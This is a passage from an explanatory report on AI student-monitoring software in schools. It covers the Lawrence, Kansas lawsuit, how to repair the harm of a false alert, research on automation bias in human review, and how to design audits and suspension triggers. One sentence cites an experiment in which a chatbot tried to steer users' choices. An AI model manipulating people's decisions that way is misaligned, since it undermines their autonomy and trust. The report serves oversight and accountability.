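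The privacy argument is serious, and the court has yet to rule on it. The others are weaker. A quarantine isn't really temporary if the school sets no end date and the student doesn't know about it. The Microsoft argument is also hard to reconcile with what the district told a parent in August 2024. Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring* reports that the parent asked to opt a child out of Gaggle, and the deputy superintendent refused on the grounds that state and federal law required the district to monitor its devices. If so, the district would have needed another way to monitor students who used Microsoft 365.

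#### The records requests

On 30 October 2025, editors of two student newspapers asked for the contracts, costs and internal messages behind the switch, and for any proof that Gaggle had deleted or returned students' data. The Kansas Open Records Act gives an agency three business days to supply records, explain a delay or refuse with a legal reason. The district acknowledged the requests but sent nothing of substance for three months. The Budget (2026), the Lawrence High newspaper and one of the two requesters, reported that in January the district asked for $12,815, including lawyers' time at $200 an hour. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence Public Schools delays public records for months, wants $13K for fulfillment* (2026) reported that the district released some ManagedMethods invoices that month.

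Vratil ruled on 8 April 2026 that the district had violated the act. She ordered it to explain by 13 April what it had searched and what it was withholding, and to release what it could free of charge. The district had found nearly 27,000 possibly relevant items. It released the first 1,800 documents a day late and stamped them confidential, although no court order required confidentiality. The Budget says the documents included students' email addresses that the district should have removed.

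At a hearing on 23 April, Swift attributed the delay to student privacy, the unusual breadth of the requests and uncertainty about the lawsuit. These difficulties were real, but the act lets an agency redact private details and object to an excessive request, and the district had done neither in time. On 1 June, Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith. She called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing" and cited evidence that officials were concerned with public perception, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026).

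On 27 July she ordered the district to pay the students $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, as Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026) reported. She rejected the district's objections to the lawyers' rates and hours. The total nearly equals three years of the savings the district expected from changing vendors.

#### What remains undecided

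The finding of bad faith concerns public records, not monitoring. No court has decided whether the district's use of Gaggle or ManagedMethods violates the Constitution.

The April ruling left that question open. Vratil held that the change of vendor did not end the case because the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, leaving the First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district. She also dismissed graduates' requests for an injunction or a declaration because the district no longer monitors them, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). The graduates' claims for damages apparently survive.

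The court has scheduled an eight- to ten-day jury trial to start on 4 January 2027, 17 months after the students sued. Students who were in their final year of school when the case began will have graduated by then.

### Repair after a false alarm

When a school finds that an alert was wrong, it should first tell everyone who received it, by the same route, including teachers who heard about it in the corridor. A record of who received the alert makes this possible.

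A school can't order the police to destroy a report, but it can send them a written statement that the alert was false and ask them to correct, seal or delete their copy under state law. If the family has to make the request, the school should supply the statement and help with the forms. Otherwise, a student who applies for a job years later may have to explain a police record that resulted from a false alert about song lyrics.

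The vendor should delete the alert from the student's profile and recalculate any score that used it. Deleting only the message may leave a Securly wellness level as low as before. Staff should also check the district's own early warning system, because a wrongful suspension adds absences and a disciplinary entry, which can both raise a student's predicted risk of dropping out. They should remove the entry and reclassify the absences.

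The school should provide tutoring to make up for the teaching the student missed, extra time for assignments and a new date for any missed exam. If the student lost a place on a team or in a play because of the suspension, the school should restore it where it still can.

The person who made the decision should apologise to the student, with the parents present if the student wants them. "We're sorry for any inconvenience" won't help much. A principal could say, "I suspended you without checking the lyrics. You told me the truth, and I should have listened." Classmates may have heard that the student was dangerous, so the student should choose whether the school says anything to them.

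### Deleting records without destroying evidence

A family may want all records of a false alert deleted, but if a district deletes all its false alerts, nobody can later count them. Lawrence's count exists only because the district still had the data when the Associated Press asked for it. Deletion can also destroy evidence the student needs for a lawsuit, and a district with something to hide could claim it deleted the records for the student's benefit.

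The law sometimes forbids deletion. An American school may not destroy a record while a parent's request to inspect it is pending, and a district that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that someone needs for a legal claim, and a student who needs data for such a claim can ask an organisation not to delete it. Some records also have fixed retention periods. Texas schools, for example, keep threat assessments until the student's 24th birthday.

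Most of the harm comes from people using the record, so a school can separate use from storage. As soon as it clears a student, it should treat each copy differently.

| Record | When the school clears the student | Final deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Alert in the student's file | Remove it | Immediately, once a sealed copy exists |
| Risk score based on the alert | Recalculate it without the alert | Immediately, with the old value in the sealed copy |
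| Sealed copy of the alert, notes and decision | Move it to a separate store that only a named records officer can open | When the time for appeals and legal claims has passed, or earlier if the family agrees and no law or audit requires it |
| Vendor's copy | Block its use for scoring and training | When the district has a complete copy and no legal duty to preserve the vendor's |
| Audit entry without name or text | Record the type of alert, the restriction, the outcome and the time taken | After several years |

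The records officer should log each time someone opens the sealed copy, and a principal considering a new alert should not have access to it. A principal who could look up old false alarms might see three of them as a pattern.

Removing the name from an audit entry does not always make it anonymous. In a school of 200 students, everyone may know who caused the only gun alert in March. A small school can record the term instead of the date and combine its figures with those of other schools before publishing them.

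## Testing whether human review and consultation work

A school's audit entries can show how often staff rejected an alert, but not whether those rejections were correct. A district therefore has to test its reviewers as well as its software, before it relies on them and regularly afterwards.

### Trusting alerts too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available information contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two types of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, like a principal who suspends a student over song lyrics that the software labelled "Critical". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, like a teacher who stops worrying about a withdrawn student because no alert has ever come.

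Staff can also ignore alerts that deserve attention. Researchers call this disuse or algorithm aversion, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. A counsellor who has dismissed 40 false alerts in a row may barely read the next one, while a principal new to the software may believe every label.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test must measure whether people leave the machine's correct output alone, as well as whether they catch its errors. If a district counted only the false alerts that reviewers rejected, someone who rejected every alert would get a perfect score.

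Studies disagree about how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real job, but expertise does not reliably protect against it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists. Their accuracy in reading mammograms fell significantly when an AI suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

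The Electronic Frontier Foundation doubts that vendors' reviewers filter out many mistakes. Its brief in the Marana case mentions a student in Kansas who had to answer questions after writing "I wanted to kill" about a fly. Gaggle says a person reviews every alert, so at least one reviewer presumably let this one through.

### Mistaken scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how professionals respond to wrong scores. When someone reports a child to the county's hotline, a worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to estimate how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. Workers see a score from 1 to 20. If the score for placement is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a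 worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so some of the scores the tool showed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

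| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |

Workers often noticed when a score understated the risk, and their suspicions proved sound. Among investigated families in the 11-to-15 range, the county went on to offer services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

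Workers were less good at noticing exaggerated risk, which is the more common error in school alerts. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers discounted scores that were too high. Mistaken "mandatory" labels led to an investigation only somewhat less often than "mandatory" labels overall. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed a visit anyway, since many of the scoring errors were small.

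The workers had heard the call, could open the original records and had mostly learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers think all of this helped, but a study of past decisions could not separate the effect of each factor. A school employee hired after the software arrived may never have learned to judge a worrying message without the software's label.

#### Racial disparities

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the same tool in 2022 and found that workers had reduced the racial disparity it would have produced on its own. The county then sent them corrected data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the corrected data.

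| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Gap | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, workers using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

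The "tool alone" figures are hypothetical because they assume that the county investigated every child whom the tool rated as high risk, which it never did. The main finding still held after the correction, with the workers' gap less than half of the tool's. But in the corrected data, the gap was already 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool. The workers therefore kept the tool from widening the existing disparity but barely reduced it.

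The accuracy comparison reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can tell from their data whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. A district that compares its counsellors with its software could have the same problem, because the result may depend on which cases the analyst leaves out.

### When people judge without a score

People who favour risk scores reply that human judgement is biased too, so the fair comparison is between staff who have a score and staff who do not. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five child protection workers decided which reported families to investigate, and could see a risk score for a random selection of them. The researchers then followed 4,681 children through hospital records.

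When teams could see a family's score, its children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this estimate falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families or simply pick those with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score summarised a family's history and left them more time to discuss what had changed.

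Without the score, the teams investigated Black children of below-median risk at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children of similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. This supports the reply about human bias, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23.

The trial is strong evidence that a score can help professionals, at least under the conditions in Colorado. The team heard the whole allegation read out before looking at the score, didn't have to use the score, and had to agree on a decision. These safeguards are missing when a principal decides alone with a "Critical" label.

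Reviewers do not reliably correct a biased system. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) tested hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany and found that they followed AI advice equally often whether or not the AI was designed to be fair. The EDPS reports that the study had 1,400 participants and that employees tended to put their company's interests above fairness. School staff may behave similarly if a superintendent praises only those who are tough on threats.

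### Designing the reviewer's job

| Design choice | In a school | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the facts before seeing the score | The reviewer reads the message and the text around it, records a view, and only then sees the label | Moderate; several experiments support it, but the benefit does not appear everywhere |
| Time per case | A limit on the number of alerts per shift | Moderate that haste increases reliance on tools; none for a particular number of minutes |
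| Authority to stop an action | A counsellor can cancel a restriction, and any reviewer can halt the system | Mostly case histories |
| Written reasons | A sentence or two naming the facts that decided the matter | Weak for improving judgement; the reasons are still needed for appeals and audits |

#### Judging the facts first

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. This can fail if the first judgement is wrong. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted AI triage advice more and accepted it more often when it agreed with their own view. A counsellor who has mistaken a joke for a threat may take a matching label from the system as proof. For suspensions and other severe restrictions, a second person should therefore judge the case independently.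 The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends this for high-stakes decisions, including disciplinary proceedings.

Vendors may offer explanations, such as highlighted phrases, as a safeguard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect AI recommendations.

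In an emergency, the on-call counsellor should see everything at once. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's advice came first.

#### Time and effort

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, suggests that its effect on automation bias depends on the task. In an experiment in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Extra time seems to make reviewers more independent, which helps most when the majority of alerts are false.

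The effort required to disagree also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. If a school's form requires a paragraph to reject an alert but only a click to confirm it, staff have a reason to confirm. Rejecting and confirming an alert should take the same effort.

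#### Authority

Poland's employment offices used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override the software's choice, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too much work and little guidance, and that some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent out automated welfare debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

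These histories do not prove that more authority would have produced better decisions. But people do use the power to refuse where managers accept it. Allegheny's workers declined about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. A school can start by telling reviewers that it expects them to reject most alerts.

#### Written reasons

Writing something down does not necessarily make people think harder. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people used a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Without any warning, they followed its recommendations 71.7% of the time. A simple warning reduced this to 53.7%. A warning that also required a written response gave 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other results. The task was unlike those in schools, and participants were not accountable for what they wrote. De-Arteaga and colleagues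 cite research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, so written reasons may help more if a colleague reads them.

### Testing before use

#### Impact assessments

Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Continuous monitoring of students will usually qualify. In the assessment, the school describes what the system does, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out what could go wrong and how to reduce the risk. If a high risk remains, the school must consult the data protection regulator before using the system.

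Besides data, a children's rights impact assessment covers how the system would affect students' education, free expression, safety and right to be heard, and which students would be harmed. Students should help write it because they can tell the district, for instance, that many searches about self-harm come from someone worried about a friend.

American federal law has no general equivalent. In *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes that states create one by requiring districts to publish an assessment before they sign a contract for a high-risk system or switch one on. The assessment would give error rates, including those for different groups of students where feasible, explain how to appeal, and name who must respond if the system causes harm. Parents would get a summary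 of two or three pages. The organisation also wants states to prohibit or strictly limit some uses of AI, including labelling objects as weapons.

The assessment should state whether the district will use alerts for discipline. Gaggle and GoGuardian said they did not intend their products for that purpose, according to a 2022 Senate investigation that the Electronic Frontier Foundation quotes. A district that plans to suspend students because of alerts therefore can't assume the vendor has tested the product for that use.

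#### A trial in which alerts trigger no action

The district can run the software for a term or longer without letting it restrict anyone or alert principals, teachers or the police. Two counsellors independently read each alert, without seeing its severity label, and decide whether the student needs help. The district can use their disagreements to judge how uncertain its count of false alerts is.

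The counsellors can't ignore a student who is writing a suicide note. They should respond to a worrying message as they would if a friend of the student had shown it to them, and record that the case is no longer part of the trial. Families also need to know about the trial, because it involves reading students' writing. A district can reduce how much of that writing is read by first testing the software on invented messages.

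A short trial provides only a rough estimate of the share of alerts that are correct. The invented district, which gets 339 alerts a year, would receive about 34 in a month. If four of those were correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%. A full year with 40 correct alerts would narrow the range to 9% to 16%.

Missed students are even harder to count. Of the 9,661 students the software does not flag, ten are in danger. If counsellors checked a random 500 of these students, they would more likely than not find none of the ten, and they would have intruded on 500 students. A better method is to take the students staff already know were in danger that term and count how many the software flagged.

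#### Night-time drills

Most vendors monitor around the clock, so the district should also test its procedure when the offices are closed. One official prepares an alert about an invented student, warns the police dispatchers that it is a drill, and has it sent at 10 p.m. on a Saturday. The official then records:

- how long it takes for a trained person to answer;
- whether that person can find a parent's number without the school network;
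- whether they know how to reach the local mobile crisis team;
- whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

In Baltimore County, the reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, but the principal still acted on it. A drill that ended when reviewers rejected the alert would not have revealed this fault.

One successful drill is weak evidence that a procedure works. A procedure that fails one night in five will pass a single drill 80% of the time, three in a row about half the time, and ten in a row only about one time in nine. The district should spread its drills over the year, include a school holiday, and sometimes tell the first person on the list not to answer.

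#### Contract terms

The district can't check any of this later without the vendor's logs. Besides the evidence for individual appeals, the contract should give the district a record of every item the software flagged, with the label, the recipients and the time of each step. The record should include items the vendor's reviewers discarded, because without them nobody outside the company can tell whether the reviewers are rejecting real requests for help. The flagged items are students' private writing, so an auditor should read a sample with the names removed instead of copying everything.

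The Federation of American Scientists recommends that a district's contract with a vendor include a right to an independent audit, yearly performance updates, and a right to end the contract over serious failures or civil rights concerns. The contract should also let the district insert test messages and require the vendor to give notice before changing its model. The EDPS advises organisations to reassess human review after each update, because reviewers may have learned to spot errors that the new version no longer makes.

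### An invented audit

After a year, the invented district checks its records. Reviewers dismissed 17 of the software's 339 alerts, although the earlier trial suggests that about 299 were false.

Even if all 17 dismissals were right, the reviewers upheld about 282 false alerts and raised the share of correct alerts only from 11.8% to 12.4%. A counsellor who recognised 90% of the false alerts would have dismissed about 270 of them. The most likely explanation is that reviewers approve alerts as a matter of routine.

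An auditor who finds that reviewers uphold nearly every alert should rule out an innocent explanation before concluding that they approve by routine. If "uphold" only means "a counsellor should talk to this student", a cautious reviewer might reasonably uphold nearly everything. The auditor can help settle the question by checking how long reviewers spent on each alert, since nobody can read a page and the surrounding conversation in eight seconds. The auditor can also mix 20 harmless and 20 serious invented messages into the ordinary queue, because a reviewer who approves by routine will uphold all 40.

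#### Whether consultation came first

The district's rules require consultation before certain restrictions are imposed, except in an emergency. Staff imposed 60 of these restrictions, 12 of them in emergencies. Of the other 48, 36 (75%) were imposed after consultation, and the remaining 12 broke the rules.

The district could inflate the rate to 80% (48 out of 60) by counting the emergencies as successes. The auditor should leave them out and check separately whether each one met the test for the emergency exception and whether staff consulted the family soon enough afterwards. If four of the 12 were not real emergencies, 52 restrictions needed prior consultation and 16 did not get it, so the rate falls to 69%.

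The auditor should also check whether the 36 consultations could have changed anything. The case files are a better source for this than the list of restrictions, which omits every proposal that staff dropped after consultation. Suppose the files show that staff held consultations on 50 proposed restrictions and dropped 14 of them as a result. Then consultation changed the outcome in at least 28% of cases. If staff had dropped none, the auditor would suspect that they were only notifying families.

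The district should review each of the 12 breaches individually. If nine came from one principal, that principal needs training or closer supervision. If nine happened after 4 p.m., the district probably has no counsellor available then.

#### Results by race and disability

The next table divides the same year's figures by race and, separately, by disability.

| Group | Students | Alerts | Non-emergency restrictions | Consultation came first |
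|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 1,500 | 78 | 16 | 12 (75%) |
| All other students | 8,500 | 261 | 32 | 24 (75%) |
| Students with disabilities | 1,500 | 75 | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| Students without disabilities | 8,500 | 264 | 32 | 28 (88%) |

The software flagged 5.2% of Black students and 3.1% of other students. Once flagged, Black students were also more likely to face a restriction (21% of alerts, compared with 12%). An audit that looked only at consultation rates would miss both differences, because staff consulted equally often before restricting Black students and others. Chance alone would produce a gap in restriction rates at least this large about one time in 15, so the figures do not prove that staff were unfair, but they are a good reason to read the files and compare how staff treated similar messages. The auditor can also give reviewers pairs of invented messages that differ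 only in the student's name or dialect.

For students with disabilities, the process failed at the consultation step, which staff skipped in half of these cases. A gap this large in that direction would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The auditor should ask whether staff found these students harder to interview and whether anyone called the special education team.

According to the Washington State House of Representatives, the state already requires districts to break down their discipline data by race, ethnicity, income and certain programmes, and to address the disparities they find. A district that also records whether each case began with an alert could use the same data for much of this audit.

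### When to suspend the system

The EDPS recommends giving operators the authority to halt a whole system if they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. A district should also decide in advance what will make it stop. The following triggers are judgements, and any one of them should be enough:

- an alert leads to a severe restriction before a person has read it;
- a cancelled alert still sends police to a student;
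- reviewers uphold most of the harmless test messages or reject a clearly serious one;
- more than one in ten non-emergency restrictions lack prior consultation;
- a disparity between groups persists after the district has tried to correct it;
- the vendor withholds logs or changes its model without notice.

The invented district meets the fourth condition and probably the third. It should stop imposing non-emergency restrictions based on alerts, but it can keep the software running for now. Counsellors can still receive alerts about self-harm and talk to the students, and staff can still act in an emergency, because the emergency exception depends on what a person has read. Restrictions can resume once reviewers pass a new set of test messages and principals show in simulated cases that they consult first. The district should then repeat the audit every month until the breaches stop.

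The EDPS sets a stricter standard, that nobody should deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Read literally, this would rule out almost any software that searches for rare dangers, because people must reject most of its alerts. A district can still defend using such software if its alerts restrict no one until a person has reviewed them. It has no good defense for a function that locks an account or calls the police unless someone intervenes, and should switch that function off permanently.

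Suspending the system does not help the students in the 12 breaches. The district should reopen their cases, hear from each student and a parent, and correct the record wherever the restriction was wrong.
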